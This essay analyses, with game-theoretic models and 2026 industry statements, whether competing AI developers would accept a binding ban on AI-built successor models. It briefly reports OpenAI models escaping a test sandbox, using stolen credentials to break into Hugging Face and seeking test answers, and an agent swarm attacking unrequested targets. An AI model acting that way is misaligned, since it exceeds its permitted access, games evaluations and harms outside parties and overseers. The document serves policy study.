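# Banning AI-built successor models as a way for competing developers to restrain each other

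## What the ban would prohibit and why rivals might want it

A proposed ban on AI-built successor models would apply to the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It would prohibit them from letting AI do most or all of the work of designing and training their next, more capable models. Developers already get a good deal of help from AI in building AI, and they expect to get much more.

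Some of the people who run AI companies describe using AI to build successor models as dangerous, but they continue to do it and ask for everyone to slow down together. Anthropic, for example, called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. A company that one would expect to oppose a ban may therefore want one, even if it would never stop alone. Whether that wish is coherent depends on how rivals affect one another's choices and on what exactly the law would forbid, which is harder to define than it sounds.

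### Three degrees of AI building AI

AI-driven successor development means that AI systems do most or all of the work of designing and training the next, more capable model. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is this process repeated over generations, with each model helping to build a better one. The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

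People now use "RSI" for quite different situations, so it helps to separate three degrees of AI involvement:

- **Assistance.** Human researchers decide what to try. AI writes code, runs experiments and analyses results, and the researchers get through more work.
- **Approval.** AI does the work, including most of the deciding. Humans sign off on proposed steps and supply the hardware.
- **Full autonomy.** AI does all of it, with no human step in the loop.

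Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a path through something like these degrees in order, from faster coding to AI that handles research on its own. The middle stage they described leaves humans more control than "approval" does, since humans still set the direction. One professor doubted that any human role would last once humans became the bottleneck: "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

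In practice, approval may differ little from full autonomy. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, compares the human approver to a judge deciding on bail, who will seldom go against an opaque system that has labelled a defendant "high-risk". An engineer would find it harder still to overrule a superhuman system arguing that its even more capable successor is safe. This is a good reason to count approval, along with full autonomy, as AI-driven successor development and to leave assistance outside. The difficult boundary is then between assistance and approval, where the definition depends on the word "most".

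Much public disagreement about whether RSI has begun comes from ignoring these distinctions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the essay behind the June call for a pause, defines RSI as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet." Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that RSI "is starting to happen" across the industry. He meant AI's growing ability to build the next generation, a definition that also covers AI assistance. Both statements can be true, and a ban that used the term "RSI" without defining it would be ambiguous.

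### How far it has gone by late 2026

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent about eleven weeks between August and October 2026 with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

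The factor of two is uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. AI may also look better on tasks with clear answers than it would on messier work. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR's private case may therefore be stronger than its public one, though nobody outside can check. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it does accept model access and usage credits from them (Chan and Huamani 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

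Doubling the overall rate of progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, gives the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. AI help speeds up only improvements in the methods. Suppose methods used to account for half of all growth. To double the total while computing power grows at its old rate, progress in methods has to triple. That progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold boost at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps tenfold now, because the easiest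 ideas are found first. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. The equal weighting is an assumption, and if computing power for experiments limits progress more than labour does, the implied boost is larger.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components were becoming automated with humans still involved. On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the same interview, he said that Google would not withdraw human oversight entirely, according to 羅's Chinese-language report, *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (2026).

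The two Google statements conflict less than they seem to. Both news reports explain RSI as AI helping people to design, code and test the next models, and such help can be valuable in many places without yet speeding up the whole pipeline. Google also released further models between the two statements. Incentives probably matter as well, since a company has reason to find little acceleration when assessing its own safety risks and a lot when its executives are promoting new products.

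This evidence does not show that any developer has moved past AI assistance. The public record shows a large gain from assistance at one company and an uncertain one at another. The large gain gives a rough estimate of how much a developer would slow down by stopping alone. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, giving up AI help entirely would cut its pace from 2.0 to about 1.2 times the old rate, a loss of two fifths. A ban on AI-driven successor development alone would leave assistance in place and slow developers less today, but it would close off the larger gains they expect next. Rivals also cannot see how much AI is speeding up one another's work, and each has reason to fear that the others are further along than they admit.

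Official thresholds do not yet settle where a ban on AI-driven successor development would draw the line. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which is met when capabilities advance, or are expected to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended securities filing, based on what it expects from future models. But the threshold measures speed, while a ban would depend on who does the work, and a company could double its pace with humans in charge or hand over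 the work and gain little.

### Race pressure and the value of a shared rule

Suppose two bakery owners on the same street would both like Sundays off. If only one closes, it loses customers to the other, some of them permanently. So both open, and over a month they sell about as much bread as they would have in six-day weeks. If the town required bakeries to close on Sundays and fined those that didn't, both owners would get the day off without losing customers. Both might well vote for the rule, although neither would have closed alone.

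Race pressure is the push to move faster than one thinks safe because a rival may otherwise get ahead. It takes away the bakers' day of rest and the time AI developers need to test and understand a model before relying on it to build another. A commitment device limits one's own later choices so that others can rely on them. The fine is a commitment device for each baker because it gives the neighbour a reason to believe that the shop will stay shut.

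Three terms from game theory describe the bakers' situation. A player's payoff is the net benefit they get from a given combination of everyone's choices. A dominant strategy is a choice that gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. Without the rule, opening on Sundays is the dominant strategy for each baker. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Without the rule, the only equilibrium is for both bakers to open. A large enough fine for opening changes the payoffs so that closing becomes the dominant strategy.

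The comparison fails in two ways that make an AI ban harder. A baker can easily see whether a rival is open, but AI development happens inside data centres, where rivals can't easily observe it. Extra sales one Sunday also don't help a baker sell more the next, whereas a better AI model may help to build its successor, so a developer that cheats for a few months could gain a lasting lead.

A binding ban is a prohibition that applies to all covered developers and carries penalties. Three other arrangements resemble it and work differently.

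In a one-sided pause, a single developer stops while its rivals can continue. This removes that developer's own contribution to the danger, but it falls behind. A voluntary pledge covers several developers but carries no penalty, so each has to guess whether the others will keep their word once doing so becomes a serious disadvantage. A waiting period is a required delay before a new frontier model may be used to improve later models. It can be as binding as a ban, but it slows the cycle of models improving their successors without ending it.

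Amodei's proposal is closer to a waiting period than to a ban. The essay defines "pacing" as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and not as halting training. The only step Anthropic takes alone is to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Limits on the rate of progress come only with the later steps, which require agreement across the industry and then among governments, so Anthropic has not offered to slow down without its rivals.

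### The argument in five premises

The case that rivals could want a binding ban has this form:

1. Each developer fears falling behind if it stops while others continue.
2. Each developer prefers that all stop to that all continue.
3. No developer will stop alone.
4. A binding rule changes what each developer expects the others to do.
5. The rule can be enforced.

If all five premises hold, each developer does better with the ban than without it, and can support the ban without hypocrisy while refusing to stop first. They need different kinds of evidence, and a ban can fail if any one is false.

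Premise 1 is the easiest to believe. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the labs "need to and want to win against each other", and in 12 of the 25 interviews, preserving a competitive advantage came up as a reason to keep research-capable models in-house. But fear of falling behind supports the argument only if getting ahead would be worth the danger. Conitzer models the race as a game and finds that whether it is a prisoner's dilemma (each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to both going ahead) depends on how the expected damage compares with the benefit. Working out what kind of race it is therefore tests this premise and much of premise 3. If a developer expects its own RSI to hurt it more than it helps, it may be willing to stop alone, which would make the ban less necessary.

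Premise 2 is the most contestable. Amodei prefers a general slowdown because he thinks AI-driven progress could outrun people's ability to control the systems, and that an extra year or two spent on existing models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The essay cites an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. A developer that thinks such dangers are manageable, or that expects to win, could rationally prefer the race. Some outsiders doubt that the stated fears are sincere. *Scientific American* quoted Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology describing a "hype train" that the big AI companies were all boarding. The premise could be tested by finding out which developers would accept a binding ban, and on what terms.

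Besides a formal penalty, premise 4 requires a rule clear enough that developers can tell what it forbids, which is why the choice of prohibited act matters so much. The rule must also cover enough developers that one outside it cannot simply take the lead. Amodei concedes that some useful coordination among companies is legally difficult and will need government support.

Under premise 5, once the rule is in place, enforcers must still check whether developers comply and keep cheating unprofitable for as long as the ban lasts. Earlier bans among rivals offer some evidence of how often such enforcement has worked, though few covered an activity that is so easy to hide and could benefit a cheater so quickly.

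## Work out what kind of race it is

Developers would want a ban on using AI to build successor models only if they think recursive self-improvement (RSI) is dangerous enough to want their rivals stopped, but not so dangerous that each would hold back on its own. A simple game-theoretic model shows the range of perceived danger where both conditions hold.

### A game with one measure of danger

Conitzer's game has two developers, and each either runs RSI or holds back. A developer that runs RSI gets a benefit of 1, and its rival gets no benefit from that run. Each run also does expected damage r to both developers. If r = 1/4, one run does each of them expected damage equal to a quarter of the benefit to the developer that ran it.

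Conitzer works out two versions. In one, damage adds up, so two runs cause 2r of damage. In the other, a second run adds no damage, as would be true if RSI either ends in disaster whoever starts it or never does. The table gives one developer's payoff in each outcome, and the game is symmetric, so the rival faces the same payoffs.

| Outcome | r = 1/4, damage adds up | r = 3/4, damage adds up | r = 3/2, damage adds up | r = 3/2, damage does not add up |
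|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both run RSI | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Only this developer runs RSI | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the rival runs RSI | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither runs RSI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the first row with the third shows a developer's better choice when its rival runs RSI. Comparing the second row with the fourth shows its better choice when the rival holds back.

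With r = 1/4, each developer does better by running RSI whether the other runs it (1/2 against −1/4) or not (3/4 against 0), so running it is the dominant strategy. Both also prefer the resulting 1/2 each to the 0 they would get if neither ran it, so neither would want to be stopped. Game theorists call this a deadlock.

With r = 3/4, each developer still does better by running RSI, whether the other runs it (−1/2 against −3/4) or not (1/4 against 0). But now both end up with −1/2, when they could have had 0 if neither had run it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the two bakers'.

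If r = 3/2 and damage adds up, running RSI harms a developer more than it benefits them even if nobody else runs it, so holding back is the dominant strategy. Conitzer remarks that most people at a recent AI safety event would put r much higher. If they are right, it is puzzling that any developer races.

The last column shows one possible explanation. A single run is equally dangerous there, but a second run adds no damage. If the rival holds back, the developer does better to hold back too, getting 0 instead of −1/2. If the rival runs RSI, the damage will happen anyway, so the developer does better to run it too and take the benefit, getting −1/2 instead of −3/2. There are two equilibria, one where both run RSI and one where neither does, and both developers prefer the second. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each will settle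 for a hare if he doubts the other.

Conitzer prefers a different analogy. Two neighbours who like candles share a duplex that may have been built with extremely flammable materials. If the materials are that bad, one person's candles will burn down the whole house. Anyone living there alone would do without candles, but a tenant whose neighbour lights them every evening gains nothing by giving them up. Two sensible people could end up like this if they used to light tiny candles that gave off little heat, and each still expected the other to carry on when the shops began to stock only large ones. Conitzer suspects that AI developers are in a similar position, because they got used to each other pushing ahead when the methods were less dangerous.

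Developers often excuse racing by saying that a rival will do it anyway. That excuse makes sense in the flammable house, but in a prisoner's dilemma a developer would run RSI even if it knew its rival would not.

### When a second run adds some danger

Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between the two versions, but does not build it. The extension that follows is an addition to Conitzer's game and does not come from the literature. Let a be the extra damage from a second developer's RSI as a fraction of the first's, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much again). Two runs then do damage (1 + a)r to each side. Three comparisons settle what kind of race it is:

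- If the rival holds back, running RSI pays 1 − r and holding back pays 0. Running is better when r is below 1.
- If the rival runs RSI, running too pays 1 − (1 + a)r and holding back pays −r. The difference is 1 − ar, so running is better when r is below 1/a.
- If both run RSI, each gets 1 − (1 + a)r, and if neither does, each gets 0. Both prefer racing when r is below 1/(1 + a).

Since a is at most 1, the boundaries always come in the same order: 1/(1 + a), then 1, then 1/a.

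| r | r when a = 1/2 | Kind of race | Without a ban | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/(1 + a) | Below 2/3 | Both prefer racing | Both run RSI | Unwanted: both lose by it |
| 1/(1 + a) to 1 | 2/3 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both run RSI and wish neither had | Wanted, but needs enforcement |
| 1 to 1/a | 1 to 2 | Stag hunt | Both run RSI or neither does | Wanted, and needs mainly assurance |
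| Above 1/a | Above 2 | Nobody races | Neither runs RSI | Redundant |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that fully trusts its rival to obey the ban still gains 1 − r by breaking it, so the ban works only if a cheater expects a penalty larger than that. In the stag hunt, a developer that trusts its rival has no incentive to cheat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race between nation states, concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they do not change the payoffs. In its model, players race even though they expect to end up worse off, because moving first beats coming second. The conclusion holds for a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt the payoffs already favour restraint, so a pause can succeed by changing only what each side expects.

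The kind of race depends a good deal on a, which writers on the subject seldom estimate. If the danger is that nobody yet knows how to control very capable AI, two developers who run RSI share the same ignorance, and a is close to 0. As a approaches 0, the prisoner's dilemma disappears and the race is a stag hunt whenever r is above 1. If the danger is a separate accident at each company, a is close to 1. For example, if each run has an independent 10% chance of causing the same catastrophe, two runs have a 19% chance, which makes a equal to 0.9. The stag hunt then almost disappears, and a ban needs real penalties.

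Competition might even push a above 1 if two developers racing each other are both more careless than one working alone. Between 1/a and 1, each would then want to run RSI only if the other did not. That is a game of chicken, and whichever developer was better at convincing the other that it would go first would threaten a ban.

Even when developers mainly need assurance about each other, they may need a lot of it. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when p is at least 1 − (r − 1)/(r(1 − a)). With a = 1/2, a developer needs to be only about 33% sure that its rival will hold back if r = 3/2, but 82% sure if r = 1.1. So when r is just above 1, a stag hunt takes nearly as much checking as a prisoner's dilemma.

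More developers make a prisoner's dilemma more likely. If every further run adds damage ar, then n developers all prefer racing to mutual restraint only when r is below 1/(1 + (n − 1)a). With a = 1/2, that boundary falls from 2/3 for two developers to 1/3 for five. The upper boundary stays at 1, so the range of r that produces a prisoner's dilemma widens. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. It finds a critical number of firms above which all of them race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work), even though reaching it has negative expected value for them.

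### When rivals can respond to each other

In Conitzer's game, developers choose once, but real developers choose month after month and can respond to each other, which changes the game more than one might expect.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to develop at every moment, from zero to a maximum speed of one. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

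The outcome depends on the risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster. If the rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing flat out is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research. Between the two boundaries, both racing and pacing are equilibria. In one example, g is 1/2, α is 2 and β is 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The rate of disaster is 0.9, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. If the firms start level with each other and with safety research, each firm's future is worth 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, in units of current profit.

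The lower boundary is exactly the point at which both firms begin to prefer pacing. Whenever both want to slow down, they can, so there is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that breaks away knows that its rival will see it and race in response, leaving it no better off than if both had raced from the start.

That depends on the rival noticing a breakaway. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal models become visible only after a delay. Suppose the rate of disaster is 0.9 whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. By their formulas, keeping pace is worth 0.40, while secretly breaking away is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and up to 0.417 if it never does. A firm that can stay hidden long enough therefore does better by cheating, and the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma even though nobody's view of the danger has changed. Embedded evaluators would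 shorten the delay, but the model's time units are too abstract to show how short it would need to be.

Developers can also misjudge which game they are in by looking at one round at a time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of many rounds in which two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each per round, and two who both develop safely get 1. Judged round by round, this is a deadlock. But unsafe play adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. If the accumulated risk exceeds about 13%, both would have done better to be safe throughout. A company that asks each quarter whether the next step is worth its risk could answer yes every time and still regret the overall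 result.

### What winning is worth

Most disagreement over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt comes from different assumptions about the prize.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the race as a very simple prisoner's dilemma. Two rival economies each care about their security, which equals their own AI capability minus ψ times the rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures rivalry. An economy that slows down to make its AI safer becomes less secure if the other keeps going, so both cut safety to the minimum. The formula has no term for disaster because, Catalini and colleagues argue, defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while the danger from AI that does not do what people intend lies in the future.

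With r effectively set to zero, everyone races, as expected. But the formula alone does not always give a prisoner's dilemma. If both economies gain one unit of capability, the security of each changes by 1 − ψ. When ψ is below 1, racing leaves both better off, which makes the game a deadlock. Racing leaves both worse off only when ψ is above 1, meaning that a rival's progress harms an economy more than equal progress of its own helps it. Otherwise, the dilemma has to come from the danger that the formula leaves out.

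The same rivalry term can be added to the extended version of Conitzer's game. If a rival runs RSI, a developer now loses ψ in position on top of the damage r. It bears that loss whether or not it runs RSI itself, so its best choice is unchanged and the boundaries at 1 and 1/a don't move. The lowest boundary falls from 1/(1 + a) to (1 − ψ)/(1 + a). With a and ψ both 1/2, the prisoner's dilemma begins at r = 1/3 instead of 2/3. Fear of losing ground, usually an argument against restraint, here widens the range in which both developers would welcome a ban.

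In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They argue that each state would prefer mutual restraint even to building superintelligence alone, and would race only if it expected the other to. They start from the same premise as those who want to race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, rival states have reason to attack the project before it finishes. An uncontrolled system that could defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it, and an advantage that large would probably come only from very rapid progress, when control is hardest. Even a controlled system would let the few people in charge of it dominate their own country.

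Katzke and Futerman's argument depends heavily on what states want. A larger military prize raises both the danger and the benefit of racing, and r is the danger divided by the benefit. They get r above 1 by assuming defensive realism, the theory that states seek above all to survive and do not pursue dominance for its own sake. A state like that gains little from winning if its rival has already stopped, so even a small danger outweighs the benefit. A state that wants supremacy, or a company that wants to dominate the market, could estimate the same danger and still find r below 1. Since Katzke and Futerman write only about states, their conclusion does not carry over to Anthropic or OpenAI without a separate argument about what those companies want.

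They also hold that verification could be "far from perfect" and still allow cooperation. Their illustrative payoffs support this: mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0, so a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. (The printed table fits the text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) But restraint takes much more trust in another of their examples. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. Both outcomes are equally bad, so it goes ahead. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90% sure that China would not build one. Calling the race a trust dilemma therefore doesn't settle how much trust restraint requires.

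Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a side that races alone may not gain a decisive advantage, because rivals can steal its models, sabotage its data centres or catch up with fewer resources than it needs to pull ahead. They start with the payoffs that an advocate of racing might assume: 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for a lone racer against 0 for the other side. In their revised payoffs, a lone racer gets 3 and two racers get 1 each, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

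The revised numbers give weaker support than that suggests. If its rival holds back, a side gets 3 whether it races or not, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so even the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back favours racing. Restraint becomes stable only if winning alone is worse than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race, which supports restraint, but the table leaves that effect out.

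An August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a formula for the boundary. If a developer's AI causes a catastrophe with probability q, and the catastrophe is d times as bad as winning is good, then building alone is worse than mutual restraint when q is above 1/(1 + d). That threshold is 10% if the catastrophe is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. In Conitzer's terms, r is dq/(1 − q), and the boundary is again r = 1. The post assumes that only the winner's AI matters, so a is 0 and the race above the boundary is always a stag hunt. One commenter objected that for someone who cares about the whole long-term future, winning could be as good as catastrophe would be bad, which makes d equal to 1 and puts the boundary at 50%.

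The post is right that how bad it is to lose does not affect this boundary. It does affect how sure a developer must be that its rival will hold back, because racing lowers a developer's odds of losing. If q is 20%, d is 9, and losing is as bad as winning is good, a developer should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% sure. A government that describes a rival's victory as the end of freedom therefore makes cooperation harder to reach, even if the race remains a stag hunt.

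Some models do not include a ban as an option. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that two countries accelerate when the gain from being first exceeds the perceived danger, and that cooperation becomes more stable when it does not. But they assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, and the players choose only between a normal pace and a faster, less careful one. Their model is therefore useful for judging a limit on the pace of development, but it cannot show whether rivals would agree not to build AGI at all.

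### When developers disagree about the danger

So far, both developers have had the same r, but in practice their estimates differ, and so do their reasons for caring. In Conitzer's version in which damage adds up, a worried developer who believes r is 3/2 would hold back whatever the other does, while a confident one who believes r is 1/4 would run RSI regardless. By each developer's own estimate, the worried one gets −3/2 and the confident one gets 3/4.

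A ban would bring both developers' payoffs to 0. The worried developer would gain 3/2 and the confident one would lose 3/4, so the confident one will not accept a ban unless someone pays it at least 3/4 or a government compels it. If the benefit of RSI is about the same size for both, the worried developer could offer anything between 3/4 and 3/2 and both would come out ahead by their own estimates. But such a payment rewards developers for sounding unafraid.

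A bargain is still possible if a second run adds only half as much damage. In that case the worried developer also runs RSI if its rival does, because 3/2 is in the stag hunt range. The ban lowers the confident developer's payoff by 5/8 and raises the worried developer's by 5/4.

Persuading a confident developer that RSI is more dangerous may not make it want a ban. Suppose damage adds up and new evidence raises its estimate from 1/4 to 3/4. Two developers who both believed that would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and both would want a ban. But this developer faces a rival that will hold back in any case, so it can gain 1/4 by running RSI alone and still loses from a ban. It stops willingly only when its own estimate passes 1. A developer that promises to stop whatever its rivals do therefore removes some of their reason to accept a rule, which is an argument for making such promises conditional.

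Developers' estimates of the danger differ enough to put them in different games. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more for an AI catastrophe. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the probability is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is "probably non-negligible". If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% chance gives an r of about 0.09, a 10% chance gives 1 and a 25% chance gives 3. Three developers who held these probabilities but agreed on every payoff would respectively want no ban, be on the edge of wanting one, and be ready to stop alone.

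Two parties can also agree on the probability and disagree about r because they would bear different losses. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's economic output per person. By that standard, a country facing RSI with a 1% chance of killing everyone has an r above 1 unless the benefit is worth more than a year of its output. A company that counts only its own profits has an expected loss of 1% of its value, so if RSI would add a tenth to that value, its r is 0.1. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster likewise hurts firms only by ending their profits. Real executives would die too and presumably give that some weight, but the government may still want a ban that its companies have no selfish reason to accept.

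A developer's position in the race matters as well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race to superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pause, which is safe but slower. When the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable, its formulas imply that two evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Each would still race if the other did until catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad, so between these two thresholds the race is a stag hunt.

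Now suppose that the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states raced or both paused. The leader pauses whatever the other does once catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. The state behind keeps racing until catastrophe is about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, because the leader's pause is its best chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues use "Subversion" for the cases in between, where the leader pauses and the state behind races. Both states see the same danger, but a ban that relied on the leader's goodwill would mostly help the state behind.

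### Questions for placing a real race

Nobody can measure r or a directly. An analyst can get a long way by asking developers, or people who know them well, what they would do in particular circumstances:

1. Would this developer run RSI if it were certain that no rival would? If it would, r is below 1 for that developer, and a ban has to make cheating costly. If it would not, reassurance may do most of the work.
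2. Would it run RSI if it were certain that a rival was already doing so? A developer that answers no to both questions will hold back without a ban, and one that answers no to the first and yes to this one is in a stag hunt.
3. Would it rather that everyone ran RSI or that nobody did? Only a developer that prefers nobody has a reason of its own to support a ban.
4. Whose losses is it counting? The answers may change if the question goes to the board, the staff, the investors or the government.
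5. Does the danger come from a gap in knowledge that all developers share, or from accidents that each could have separately? Shared ignorance makes a small and favours assurance, while separate accidents make it large and favour penalties.
6. How long could a rival run RSI before anyone noticed? A race that is a stag hunt when rivals can see each other may be a prisoner's dilemma when they cannot.
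7. Does any developer think it can win only if the leader stops? It may support a ban in public and plan to break it.
8. Do all the developers that a ban would cover give similar answers? If one of them would run RSI whatever the others did, someone has to pay or compel it, however much the rest want the rule.

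## Find out whether developers would accept a binding ban

The heads of the largest AI companies spent much of 2026 talking about slowing down. Their public statements are some evidence of whether developers prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but they are easy to misread because a developer can want three different things. It can want a ban, under which nobody, itself included, hands the building of successor models to AI. It can want a slower pace, with the same work but more time for safety. Or it can want its rivals bound, whether or not it is bound too. Most of the statements support a slower pace and several support rules for rivals, but no head of a leading American developer has clearly asked for a ban.

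### What the companies said between June and November

On June 4, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed to verify a slowdown and other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably slowed down too. Anthropic also wanted several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop on the same terms, with agreement on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. This is a forecast of the company's own behaviour, and nobody can test it until the verification systems exist. Anthropic ruled out pausing first, arguing that a one-sided pause would mostly change which lab was in front.

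A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, The Decoder reported.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. They reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face and look for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

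A week after the disclosure, 1,224 employees of competing labs published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

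Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, relays a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, but xAI was conspicuously missing. They agreed that tools for pacing AI development should exist, but not on whether to use them. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wanted the option of a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development", while a colleague who posts as viemccoy wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Since both could sign the letter, we can infer little from the number of signatures about how many would accept a ban.

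In early September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

On September 12, Amodei published the essay on pacing the frontier. With the Hugging Face attack in mind, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could take over the whole internet. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", which leaves room for a ban, but none of the essay's three steps is a ban. Amodei also expected that coordinated pacing would slow developers without any of them losing commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead.

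Three rivals replied within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct". None said how much slower progress should be. Altman later said that pacing does not mean stopping, and that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

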